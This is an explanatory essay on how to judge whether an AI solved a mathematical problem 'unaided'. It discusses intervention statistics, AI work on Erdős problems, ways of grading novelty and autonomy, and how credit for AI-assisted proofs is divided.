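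All of these numbers are estimates. OpenAI explained an earlier version of the method in September. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. This exclusion can distort the success rate. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures should not be read as one trend.

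How to read the 46% also depends on what counts as an intervention. A researcher who approves a command, answers a question from the agent or types "carry on" has played a small part in the work. If OpenAI counted all of these as interventions, the 46% reflects a strict standard. If it counted only corrections, agents needed people more often than the figure indicates.

The rise from 23% to 46% may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegated, as OpenAI itself warned, so it does not show that the agents became twice as good. At the success rates above, a team that split its tasks evenly between monitoring and serving code would have an overall rate of 52%. If the team shifted to three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, its rate would rise to 65.5% with the same agents.

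The remaining 75% is not a failure rate, because it includes any task that an agent finished after one correction. The summary of Udinmwen's article for TechRadar says that agents "fail 75%" of the complex coding tasks, a figure apparently reached by subtracting 25 from 100.

Anthropic publishes a similar-sounding figure that measures something else. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if a person stepped in or Claude did not finish it. Anthropic also weights tasks by the time a person would need and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Comparing 46% with 26% therefore does not show that OpenAI's agents are more autonomous.

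### Where the idea came from

The operational reading does not distinguish a brilliant new argument from a routine one. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this limit. Their rules deal with unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and the lack of comparisons between models, but not with overlap with earlier work. For that reason, the benchmark uses open problems, which have no complete solution to copy. Even so, they write, a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed may be enough to solve a famous problem. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, although he makes an exception for three famous ones.

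OpenAI's percentages also don't measure who came up with the ideas. In interviews for the November report, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights. An agent could carry out every experiment without interruption in both cases, so the success rate would not show whether the agent had contributed to the ideas.

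People who favour the operational reading can answer that "unaided" is used this way for humans too. A student who proves a theorem alone, using a standard technique, has still proved it unaided. If the technique was new, the supervisor will report that separately.

People who hold this view can also point out that a verdict on originality may take months. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 six times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six proofs contained three distinct arguments, but they said a proper opinion would take time. It was clear as soon as the runs ended whether the proofs were correct and whether anyone had helped.

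This operational reading seems right about the meaning of the word, but it does not help much when an agent recites a proof from its training data. Nobody stepped in, yet it would be strange to say the agent solved the problem unaided. The reading needs a second condition, that the agent did not already have the answer, and checking that still requires looking at the literature. Rediscovered proofs raise the same difficulty.

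### When the clock starts

Suppose the manager in the delivery example knows that the eastern suburbs are the hard part of the route. She could say so in the first instruction and then leave the agent alone, or she could add the same sentence ten minutes later. The agent gets the same help in both cases, but only the second counts as an intervention.

The Level 4 procedure has the same problem. The 20-hour session was unaided if the run begins when the researcher approves the plan, but not if it begins with the first instruction, because the run then includes the approval and the answers to the agent's clarifying questions. Choices between runs can also go uncounted, as they did in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

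One reply is that every task has to start somewhere. An employee who works alone for a week after a thorough briefing has still worked alone. If the unaided period is always counted from the first instruction, and the developer publishes that instruction, readers can check whether it contained the crucial hint.

A test can also be designed to make such hints difficult to give. Epoch used one fixed, published scaffold for all 68 conjectures, so it could not add a hint about any one of them during a benchmark run. The only other human input was choosing the problems and wording the statements. The wording of problems 1 and 74 was, if anything, misleading, because it stated what Erdős had believed and the agent had to find out that it was false.

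A more serious problem is that the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much help an agent received. In a pilot on 700 programming tasks, Titov had agents solve each task in several steps instead of all at once. This roughly doubled the cost but made no stable difference to how many tasks they solved. The extra messages gave the agents almost no help, whereas a single sentence from an expert can be enough to make a proof possible. The count also depends on users' habits. An impatient researcher may interrupt an agent that was about to succeed, which lowers OpenAI's figure for a reason unrelated to the agent.

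The operational reading avoids this problem only when nobody intervened at all, because then there is no help during the run to weigh. If a person sent even one message, someone has to read it and judge what it contributed, so the claim is no longer simple, which was its appeal. This is a good reason to trust "unaided" more when it is based on a test like Epoch's, where the rules excluded intervention, than when it is based on records of ordinary work.

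## The view that the method must be new

An agent that recites a proof from its training data counts as unaided on the operational reading, as long as nobody interrupts it. People who hold the second view therefore think the operational reading is too weak. They would reserve "solved on its own" for results whose decisive idea was not already in earlier work or in the instructions. The delivery agent fails this test. Claude's work on the NIST seeds probably passes, because Claude seems to have come up with the idea of testing ordinary random number generators.

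### Why novelty might matter

One argument for this view is that an announcement can be misleading even if nobody helped the AI. When a developer announces that an AI has solved a problem that had been open for fifty years, most people conclude that the AI supplied something mathematicians had lacked all that time. If the solution was already in a 1981 paper, mathematicians had only needed to find it.

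Whether an agent's method is new also indicates what problems it may solve next. An agent that adapts published arguments can solve problems close to those arguments, and someone who knows the literature can roughly predict which ones. An agent that finds new methods is harder to predict and may succeed on problems where no published argument can be adapted.

Mathematicians also treat each other this way. They credit a theorem to whoever proved it first, and a student who hands in a textbook proof gets no credit for discovering it, even if she wrote it out without speaking to anyone. The word "solved" suggests that the problem was unsolved until then.

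### New to its maker and new in history

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated two meanings of "new". Psychological creativity is having an idea that is new to you, even if others have had it before. Historical creativity is having an idea that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. A child who notices that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and works out that adding up the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square, is creative only in the psychological sense, because other people have known this for a very long time.

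Anything new in history is also new to its maker, but not vice versa. The arguments above use both meanings of "new". Mathematicians' rules about credit concern whether an idea is new in history, while a forecast of what an agent can do depends mostly on whether the idea was new to the agent. An idea is new to a model if the model neither absorbed it in training nor received it during the run. This is harder to establish for a model than for a child, because no one can read everything the model learned from.

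### What happened to 700 open problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report how often an AI's apparent discoveries turn out to be old. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker discarded most of the answers, and mathematicians examined the rest.

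| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that came back as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but worthless, because they solved a misread and often trivial version of the problem. Twelve more were too ambiguous to mark.

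The 13 good answers fell into four groups, which line up well with Boden's distinction.

| Outcome | Count | Problems | New to the model? | New in history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, with no earlier one known | 2 | 652, 1051 | Probably | As far as anyone knows |
| Solution to one part of a problem | 2 | 654, 1040 | Probably | As far as anyone knows |
| Rediscovery | 4 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | Probably | No |
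| Existing solution found in the literature | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | No | No |

Anyone who had announced all 13 as new would have been wrong about nine. If the method must also be new, problem 652 doesn't belong in the first row either, because its solution follows immediately from published results.

Problem 397 shows how simple a rediscovery can be. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether only finitely many products of different C's are equal to each other. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, which begins with

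C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

The check takes two lines. C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so we only need 20 × 70 × 3.96 to equal 6 × 924, and both are 5,544. Essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and someone on a web forum had called it too easy. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose writers seemed unaware that they had settled one of Erdős's questions.

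The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied the answer from the earlier source rather than rediscovered it. They found none, but the logs don't record what a model absorbed in training. Feng and colleagues therefore warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces something from its training data without acknowledging the source. Formal verification doesn't detect this, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether it is copied or original.

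The slowest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether the solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point, nine solutions appeared to be new. The number fell to five as the team and outside experts looked further, and to four after publication. None was removed from the count because of a mathematical error.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. "Open" on the website means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. That is a weak test of novelty, and an AI that solves such a problem may have been the only one working on it.

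### The trade-off that Tao saw

Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track AI-assisted work on the Erdős problems. In a January 2026 post on general trends in that record, he wrote that the more of the work AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be.

| AI's part in the work | Typical solution |
|---|---|
| All of it | Short, and mostly a standard technique |
| Modifying an existing solution | An improvement, such as turning a partial solution into a full one |
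| Crucial calculations or key steps, in long exchanges with people | Moderately complicated and new |
| Secondary tasks, such as code, references and pictures | A difficult research paper |

For many of the fully autonomous solutions, someone later found a very similar result with a similar proof in the literature.

Feng and colleagues' survey of other AI results supports this. They listed eight Erdős problems that an AI had solved fully and autonomously by early February, with apparently new solutions. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who was partly responsible for four of them, including problem 728, stresses that those solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. A fifth, problem 652, reduces immediately to published work. A sixth, problem 281, turned out to have an older solution.

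Such a record has weaknesses, though. People mostly report successes, and Feng and colleagues complain that evidence for AI speeding up science is often one-sided in this way. The trade-off may also arise because people tend to step in when a model fails on its own, so hard problems get more human help regardless of how well the model can produce new ideas.

The pattern did not last long. In April 2026, a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof of problem 1196 by a method that specialists considered new. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 Erdős conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully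 applied to this problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Human mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and a group that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture.

Gowers made his remark in a companion paper that OpenAI released with the proof. The proof's only listed author was "OpenAI", which doesn't show how much people contributed. Epoch's later runs on FrontierMath Erdős are better evidence about autonomy. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra settled five difficult conjectures without human guidance, so high autonomy is no longer limited to easy problems. It is less clear whether highly autonomous proofs still tend to use familiar methods, because Adamczewski and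 Bloom postponed judging how original these five were.

### Two problems with opposite histories

Problem 281 concerns covering the whole numbers with sequences of evenly spaced numbers. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution was at first considered a success, but then someone noticed that older work already contained a solution, though with a different proof. Feng and colleagues class the result as redundant in one passage of their paper but also include it in a table of new autonomous results.

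Both descriptions are defensible, because the answer was already known but GPT-5.2 Pro's way of reaching it was apparently new. Problem 281 should therefore count as a success under the view that the method must be new, but not under the view that the problem must have been unsolved. Mathematicians value new proofs of old theorems, but a headline saying that the model had solved an open problem would still have been false.

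Problem 1196 had the opposite outcome. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, typed the problem into ChatGPT without knowing its history. Several specialists had already tried to solve it.

The problem concerns primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Each number n in such a set gets the score 1/(n log n), using natural logarithms, and we add up the scores. Erdős conjectured that the set of all prime numbers has the highest possible total, about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved it in 2022. Larger numbers have lower scores, and problem 1196 is whether the highest possible total approaches 1 if we allow only numbers above some x and let x grow. Lichtman had proved that this limit is at most about 1.399.

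*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents the four-step method that came from the model's proof.

1. Take a number and divide it by a randomly chosen prime power. Repeat until you reach 1. This gives a chain, such as 12, 6, 3, 1.
2. Choose the probabilities as follows. If q is a power of the prime p, divide n by q with probability log p / log n. From 12, the chance of dividing by 2 is about 28%, by 4 also 28%, and by 3 about 44%. A standard formula guarantees that these probabilities always add up to 1.
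3. Each number in a chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. The chances that a random chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.
4. Reverse the process, so that the chain climbs from 1 towards infinity. It then passes through a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), which is exactly the score of n. So the scores in a primitive set of large numbers add up to barely more than 1.

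Earlier work had implicitly used a different chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so takes 12 to 4, 2 and 1. Tao told Scientific American that everyone had begun with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Alexeev and colleagues write that researchers seem to have overlooked the new method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. The method also gave them a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and settled another conjecture from 1966, problem 1217.

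Tao and Lichtman co-wrote the paper, and another of its eight authors works at OpenAI, so they are not disinterested judges. But Lichtman had tried to prove this conjecture and got stuck, so few people would be more likely to recognise an old idea in the proof.

The formula in step 2 was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics, but apparently nobody had used it on primitive sets before. Tao also thinks problem 1196 may have been easier than people had expected, so the solution is stronger evidence that an AI can have a new idea than that it can solve a very hard problem.

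### Grading autonomy and significance separately

A single word such as "solved" cannot describe all these cases. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, suggest grading each result on two axes, loosely modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. One axis is autonomy, with three levels:

- H, primarily human: AI contributed only minor or auxiliary parts.
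- C, collaboration: people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The other axis runs from 0 to 4. The table places Google DeepMind's own results on both.

| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty: suitable for a student exercise | | | Problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
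| 1. Minor novelty: new, but short of a research paper | | | Problem 1051 |
| 2. Good enough for a research journal | Two papers | Two papers | One paper, on eigenweights |
| 3. Major advance: worthy of the top five journals | | | |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough | | | |

The paper at level A2 calculates constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. Mathematicians posed the questions, and Aletheia answered them using algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the people who first ran into the problem.

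The scale shows that an autonomous result can be unimportant, and it makes progress easy to follow. In March 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* said that no autonomous result had come close to level 3. Gowers's verdict on the unit distance proof two months later would place the proof at that level, at least for significance, because *Annals of Mathematics* is one of the five journals that define it.

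But the second axis does not measure whether the method is new. Its two lowest levels mention novelty, while the upper three depend on the importance of the result and where mathematicians would publish it, so a routine technique that settles an important question can be graded above a clever new idea that settles a trivial one. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 281 does not fit naturally on the scale, because the method was apparently new and the result was not. A third axis for originality of method would deal with such cases, though someone would still have to do the literature search behind each grade.

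### What models do in ordinary research

Famous problems are an unusual sample, because many people try many models on them and the public hears about the best attempts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) instead tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do as part of their jobs. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

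The tasks are varied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier account of the same project, mentions both graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models in that earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, but an average over such different tasks is weak evidence about originality. The finding about reused ideas is more relevant, but reusing an idea is a fault only where the task needed a new one, and plenty of good human research reuses ideas.

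InnovationEval, another Epoch test, requires agents to improve the training of AI models by finding a technique that is "novel (to them)". Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with those of a recent human-authored paper that the models had never seen, whose technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. An agent could pass by rediscovering the published technique, so a demand for historical novelty cannot explain the poor result. These are early results, and the comparison involves only one technique.

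The mathematical successes do not contradict this. A mathematician can run a model many times on a problem and keep the one proof that works. An AI system's research plan is harder to check, and Epoch graded what the models submitted. A model may be able to produce a new idea and still use a familiar one most of the time.

### Known parts in new combinations

Taken literally, the demand for a new method would disqualify most human research, because mathematicians usually solve problems with techniques that they or their colleagues have used before. Even the most original AI results above use known parts: a standard formula in problem 1196, algebraic number theory in the unit distance proof and algebraic combinatorics in the eigenweights paper. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* said that the AI results up to early 2026 seemed to come from clever manipulation or vast knowledge rather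 than genuine creativity, while admitting that creativity is subjective. Many respected human papers would also fit that description.

Boden counted unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three kinds of creativity, along with exploring an established way of thinking and transforming it. Someone who holds that the method must be new can follow her and ask only that the combination be new.

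This includes problem 1196, but it also includes too much else. Whoever first solves an open problem has by definition applied their methods to it for the first time, so the immediate reduction that settled problem 652 would count as a new combination. The defender has to distinguish using a technique where any specialist would have tried it from using one where specialists had not thought to. We can do this for problem 1196, because specialists had tried to solve it and we know how they began. For an obscure problem, there may be no failed attempts to compare with. Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could easily have found any of their four apparently new solutions, except perhaps the one to problem 1051.

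### A verdict that can always change

A single old paper can refute a claim of historical novelty, but no search can prove that such a paper doesn't exist. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved autonomously before any human. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They find it plausible that people discovered all the remaining solutions years ago but never thought them worth publishing.

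Some claims of novelty are still more credible than others. The more people have worked on a problem, the less likely it is that a solution has gone unnoticed, and a claim that has survived months of specialists' scrutiny deserves more trust than one made the day before. Problem 1196 does well on both counts. But a developer who wants to announce a result on the day of the run cannot yet know whether the claim will survive that scrutiny.

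Historical novelty can also depend on events that have nothing to do with the agent. Aletheia's solution to Problem 935 was one of the apparently new ones until Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's website, recognised the construction. He had posted it in a comment on a different problem on 20 November 2025, twelve days before the Gemini study began. Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. If van Doorn had waited a month, Aletheia's solution would have been first. It would be odd for the timing of a comment Aletheia never saw to determine whether it solved the problem on its own.

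The example suggests that "on its own" better describes a method that is new to its maker, and that whether the method is new in history should be a separate claim. Newness to the maker is not easy to establish, though. Van Doorn's comment cannot have been Aletheia's source, but Feng and colleagues say experts know this kind of argument well and a graduate student could find it as an exercise, so the model may have learned it from many other sources.

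*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* mentions a cleaner test: train a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and compare its discoveries with those of humans. If the model found a theorem that people first proved after that date, the theorem would be new to the model even though we already knew it. With ordinary models, only the developer can search the training data, and a search that finds copied sentences may still miss an idea that the model learned from different wording.

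## The view that credit must be divided among contributors

People who hold the third view say that every result depends on many contributions, so an honest report should list them and avoid the word "unaided". They no longer ask whether the agent worked alone, because its method may come from its training data, a website comment or a forgotten paper, and nobody can trace every source.

### Why "unaided" may be the wrong word

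A result in Banach space theory, which studies certain infinite-dimensional spaces, shows how long such a list can get. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, present solutions to five open problems, with proofs that came mainly from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. No mathematician suggested the steps. One problem concerns two families of operators, which are maps between such spaces. Its contributors include:

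- Pełczyński, who introduced one of the families and proved early results connecting it to the other
- Kevin Beanland, whose question grew out of a 2008 paper with George Androulakis, and who later posted it online and proposed it for this project
- OpenAI, which built the model, and everyone whose writing the model learned from
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which produced an essentially correct proof
- Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva, who ran the project, checked the proof and edited it

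Without any one of these, the proof would not exist in this form, or nobody would have good reason to believe it. The model had no human help with the mathematics while it searched, but a reader learns much more from the list than from that fact alone.

A list of contributors is also easy to update when new facts emerge. The 1977 paper on Erdős problem 333 refuted the announcement that an AI had solved it first, but a list would only have needed another entry. A list can also include what each person said to the agent, which a count of interventions leaves out.

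The obvious objection to this argument is that, by the same standard, no human has ever done anything unaided. When we say that a climber reached a summit unaided, we accept that other people made the boots and deny only the help that listeners would otherwise suspect.

But that defence works only if speaker and listener have the same kinds of help in mind. Although we know roughly what a climber normally carries, few readers know what an agent normally has access to. "Unaided" can rule out at least four kinds of help, so a developer who doesn't say which ones are meant leaves readers to guess.

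### The extended mind

Someone could avoid listing an agent's tools by arguing that they are part of the agent. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can happen partly outside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he learns. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another person, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he uses it as Inga uses her memory. Their argument depended partly on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting it without checking.

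An agent relates to its code interpreter and working files much as Otto relates to his notebook. If the interpreter and files are part of the agent, a program that it writes and runs is not an outside aid, and "unaided" seems fair.

The same reasoning applies to the delivery manager who uses the agent. Suppose the manager consults the agent every morning and accepts its routes without checking them. The agent is then part of the manager's mind, so the manager found the 212-kilometre route, and there is no separate AI that could have found it unaided.

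Clark and Chalmers's conditions limit both conclusions. A library that an agent downloads once and never uses again is not always at hand. The Acuavivas checked ChatGPT's proofs instead of trusting them, so ChatGPT was not part of their minds. Oddly, this implies that people have a stronger claim to an agent's work as their own when they check it less carefully.

Few people would want to award credit that way, and the extended-mind argument doesn't require it, because the argument is about where thinking happens. If a friend had written the address in Otto's notebook, the notebook could still be part of Otto's mind, but the address would be the friend's contribution. So even someone who accepts the argument still needs the list.

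### Grading each stage separately

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) give detailed guidance on what such a report should contain. They wrote it in autumn 2026 for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They divide research into four stages (posing the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it) and grade each one separately, with two scales for verification.

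| Scale | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulation (F) | F-0: people posed the problem. F-1: AI changed it in an important way. F-2: AI came up with it. |
| Solution (S) | S-0: a direct prompt. S-1: a long exchange with people. S-2: an automated search or a team of agents. |
| Checking the reasoning (A) | A-0: no complete check. A-1: the authors or their collaborators checked it. A-2: an independent expert did. A-3: a proof checker such as Lean did. |
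| Checking the computations (N) | N-0: the proof needs none. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: a certificate that others reproduced or a proof checker verified. |
| Explanation (T) | T-0: AI wrote it. T-1: the authors revised an AI draft. T-2: people led the writing. |

Different parts of a paper can have different grades. Tian and Narayanan discuss a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. Suppose someone sends a string of random bits through a noisy channel and summarises the original string in a single bit. The conjecture is that no such summary gives more information about the received string than one of the original bits does. AI systems produced the proof under the researchers' high-level direction. For an extension to longer summaries, the researchers chose the constructions and the computational questions themselves, so neither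 "AI-proved" nor "human-proved" accurately describes the whole paper.

Tian and Narayanan also insist on distinguishing the source of an argument from who checked it. Their example is a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one. To fill in the details, suppose two mathematicians have planned a four-step proof but cannot manage the third step. An AI supplies that step as a half-page lemma, and the finished proof is ten pages long.

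| What happens next | Origin of the lemma | Grade of the whole theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the lemma | AI | A-0 |
| The mathematicians check its proof, but not whether it covers every case the theorem needs | AI | A-0 |
| They check the complete argument, including the lemma's role in it | AI | A-1 |
| An expert who had no part in the work checks it all | AI | A-2 |
| Lean checks it all | AI | A-3 |

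The first row shows that nine and a half pages of careful human work cannot make up for half a page that nobody has read. The second row matters because a lemma can be correct without being the one the theorem needs. If the lemma holds only for even numbers and the theorem also uses it for odd ones, the theorem remains unproved.

The middle column never changes, because checking an argument does not make the checker its source. People easily confuse checking an argument with producing it. A mathematician who has spent a month verifying an AI's lemma may feel that it has become a joint discovery, and a developer may present a successful check in Lean as if it were evidence that the AI worked alone.

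A real result on noisy channels follows the same pattern. Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos reduced their theorem to an inequality in three variables. In long discussions with them, OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the proof of that inequality. Codex then wrote the formal proofs. The theorem has the grade A-3, although the proof of its central inequality came largely from AI.

Tian and Narayanan applied their scales to 24 recent results. People had posed the problem in every case. In 11 cases, the S grade is missing because the published descriptions did not show how the researchers had used AI to find the solution. The sample is small and was chosen to be illustrative, but it suggests that many researchers currently leave out the information needed to list the contributors.

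### Why not give percentages?

Tian and Narayanan advise against summarising a list of contributions in one number, such as "80% AI", because time, text, number of steps, originality and importance can all give different figures. The invented lemma makes up 5% of the text and 25% of the steps. If the AI took 20 minutes and the mathematicians 500 hours, the AI did less than 0.1% of the work by time. Yet without the lemma there is no theorem, so one could also say that everything depended on it, though the same is true of each of the other three steps.

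In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit when contributions depend on each other. We imagine the contributors joining one at a time, in every possible order, and give each the average of what they add when they join. If a result needs all *n* contributors, only the last to join adds anything. Each is last in an equal share of the orders, so each gets 1/*n* of the credit.

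Suppose four contributors share credit equally for the delivery route: the agent, the library's programmers, the mathematicians, and the people who built the model and scaffold. The agent gets 25%. If we list the model's builders separately from the scaffold's, the agent's share drops to 20%, although its work has not changed. The rule is precise, but it is not much use because the result depends on how finely someone divides the list of contributors.

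### The Chowla-set table

*Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues* (Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of where its ideas came from. The researchers had worked with a simplified version of Co-Scientist, an AI research system from Google.

If we start at 12 on a clock face and repeatedly move forward by the same number of hours, the number of moves it takes to return to 12 is called the order of the step. Steps of 1, 5, 7 or 11 hours have order 12, steps of 2 or 10 hours have order 6, and all other steps have order 4 or less. In a Chowla set, every member's order is greater than the number of members. Any five of the steps 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 11 form such a set, because their orders are all at least 6. A set of six would need six steps with orders above 6, and there are only four, so the largest Chowla set on a clock has five members.

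The general rule is to find the largest *m* for which at least *m* elements have an order greater than *m*. It works for every finite group, a broad class of structures that includes the clock. Aliabadi and colleagues call it the order-distribution reduction, and much of their paper builds on it. These are three of the entries in their table, in condensed form:

| Part of the paper | What the AI produced | What people contributed |
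|---|---|---|
| Order-distribution reduction | Derived the rule | Checked the proof, simplified the explanation, adjusted the notation |
| Behaviour of the largest Chowla set on ever larger clocks | Suggested directions and useful sets to consider | Supplied or substantially repaired the arguments |
| Definition of a Chowla subspace, a version of the idea for number systems that contain smaller ones | Translated the definition into the new setting | Judged the analogy meaningful, settled the final definition |

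The appendix mentions an estimate that about 80% of the useful content came from the AI. Aliabadi and colleagues decline to treat this as a measurement, because any such figure is subjective. In the first row, the AI had the main idea and people tidied it up. In the second, the AI suggested a direction and people did most of the proving. Calculating a percentage would require weighing these kinds of contribution against each other, and readers with different purposes would weigh them differently.

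The table's third row credits an AI run with translating the definition, but the appendix also states that Aliabadi had introduced Chowla subspaces in 2025, before the project began. Co-Scientist could search the web, and its logs show that it found Aliabadi's public question about them. The row should therefore have included Aliabadi's earlier paper. Readers can notice this omission only because the appendix is so thorough.

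Aliabadi and colleagues acknowledge that AI output, human repair and standard background can't always be clearly separated, and that the attributions depend on how people read the logs. Two of the six authors work for Google, which has an interest in how much credit Co-Scientist gets.

### The cost of being honest

Detailed lists also depend on people's willingness to write them. Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that if mathematicians value a theorem less because AI helped to prove it, and undisclosed help is hard to detect, the profession will penalize researchers who disclose it. The risk is greatest for researchers early in their careers, because a few results can decide whether they get a job or a grant. Acuaviva and Acuaviva add that researchers may keep AI away from their most promising ideas because they fear losing the credit if the model supplies the decisive step.

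Their remedy is to judge a theorem by its content, whatever its origin, while still requiring full disclosure. They argue for this without data on how often researchers hide AI help. They also have a stake, since they want full recognition for the kind of work they had just done. Still, the incentive they describe to hide AI help seems real, and itemising contributions makes it stronger. An author could lose much more credit from a table row saying that ChatGPT found the central idea than from a sentence thanking it for its assistance.

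AI companies have the opposite incentive, because a result looks more impressive if the model did most of the work. So we should expect academics to understate an AI's part and these companies to overstate it.

### Who gets the prize for the Riemann hypothesis?

Whoever awards a prize has to decide who gets the money, so a list of contributors is not enough. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how much the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and announced the proof on 20 November 2026. Yates (2026) says in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof is around 17 million lines of Lean code and also covers a broader version of the conjecture.

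MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge began in an easier setting, then steered the search towards another where it might be possible to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. In Tian and Narayanan's terms, this looks like a long exchange with a person (S-1), perhaps with automated search as well, and the proof has the grade A-3.

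The BBC reported on 2 December that the organisers were unsure who should get the prize money. The South Korean newspaper 부산일보 relayed the story in *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), whose title credits the solution to AI alone. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to the *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text dated September 2018, does cover divided credit among people. The institute may give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or give none. It must pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it, and it may extend the award to the people who published those insights. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) has imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to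 two mathematicians on these grounds.

Under the rules, "any person" may be eligible, apart from certain insiders. The rules don't define "person", which in American law can include a company, but they also refer to solvers' heirs, which suggests that the institute was thinking of human beings. Claude is almost certainly ineligible on either reading, but it is less clear whether Anthropic is eligible.

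If the institute cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may withhold the prize, so the record of what Alpöge and Claude each did could matter a great deal. The public may not see how the institute weighs that record, because the rules keep deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its governing bodies agree to release them.

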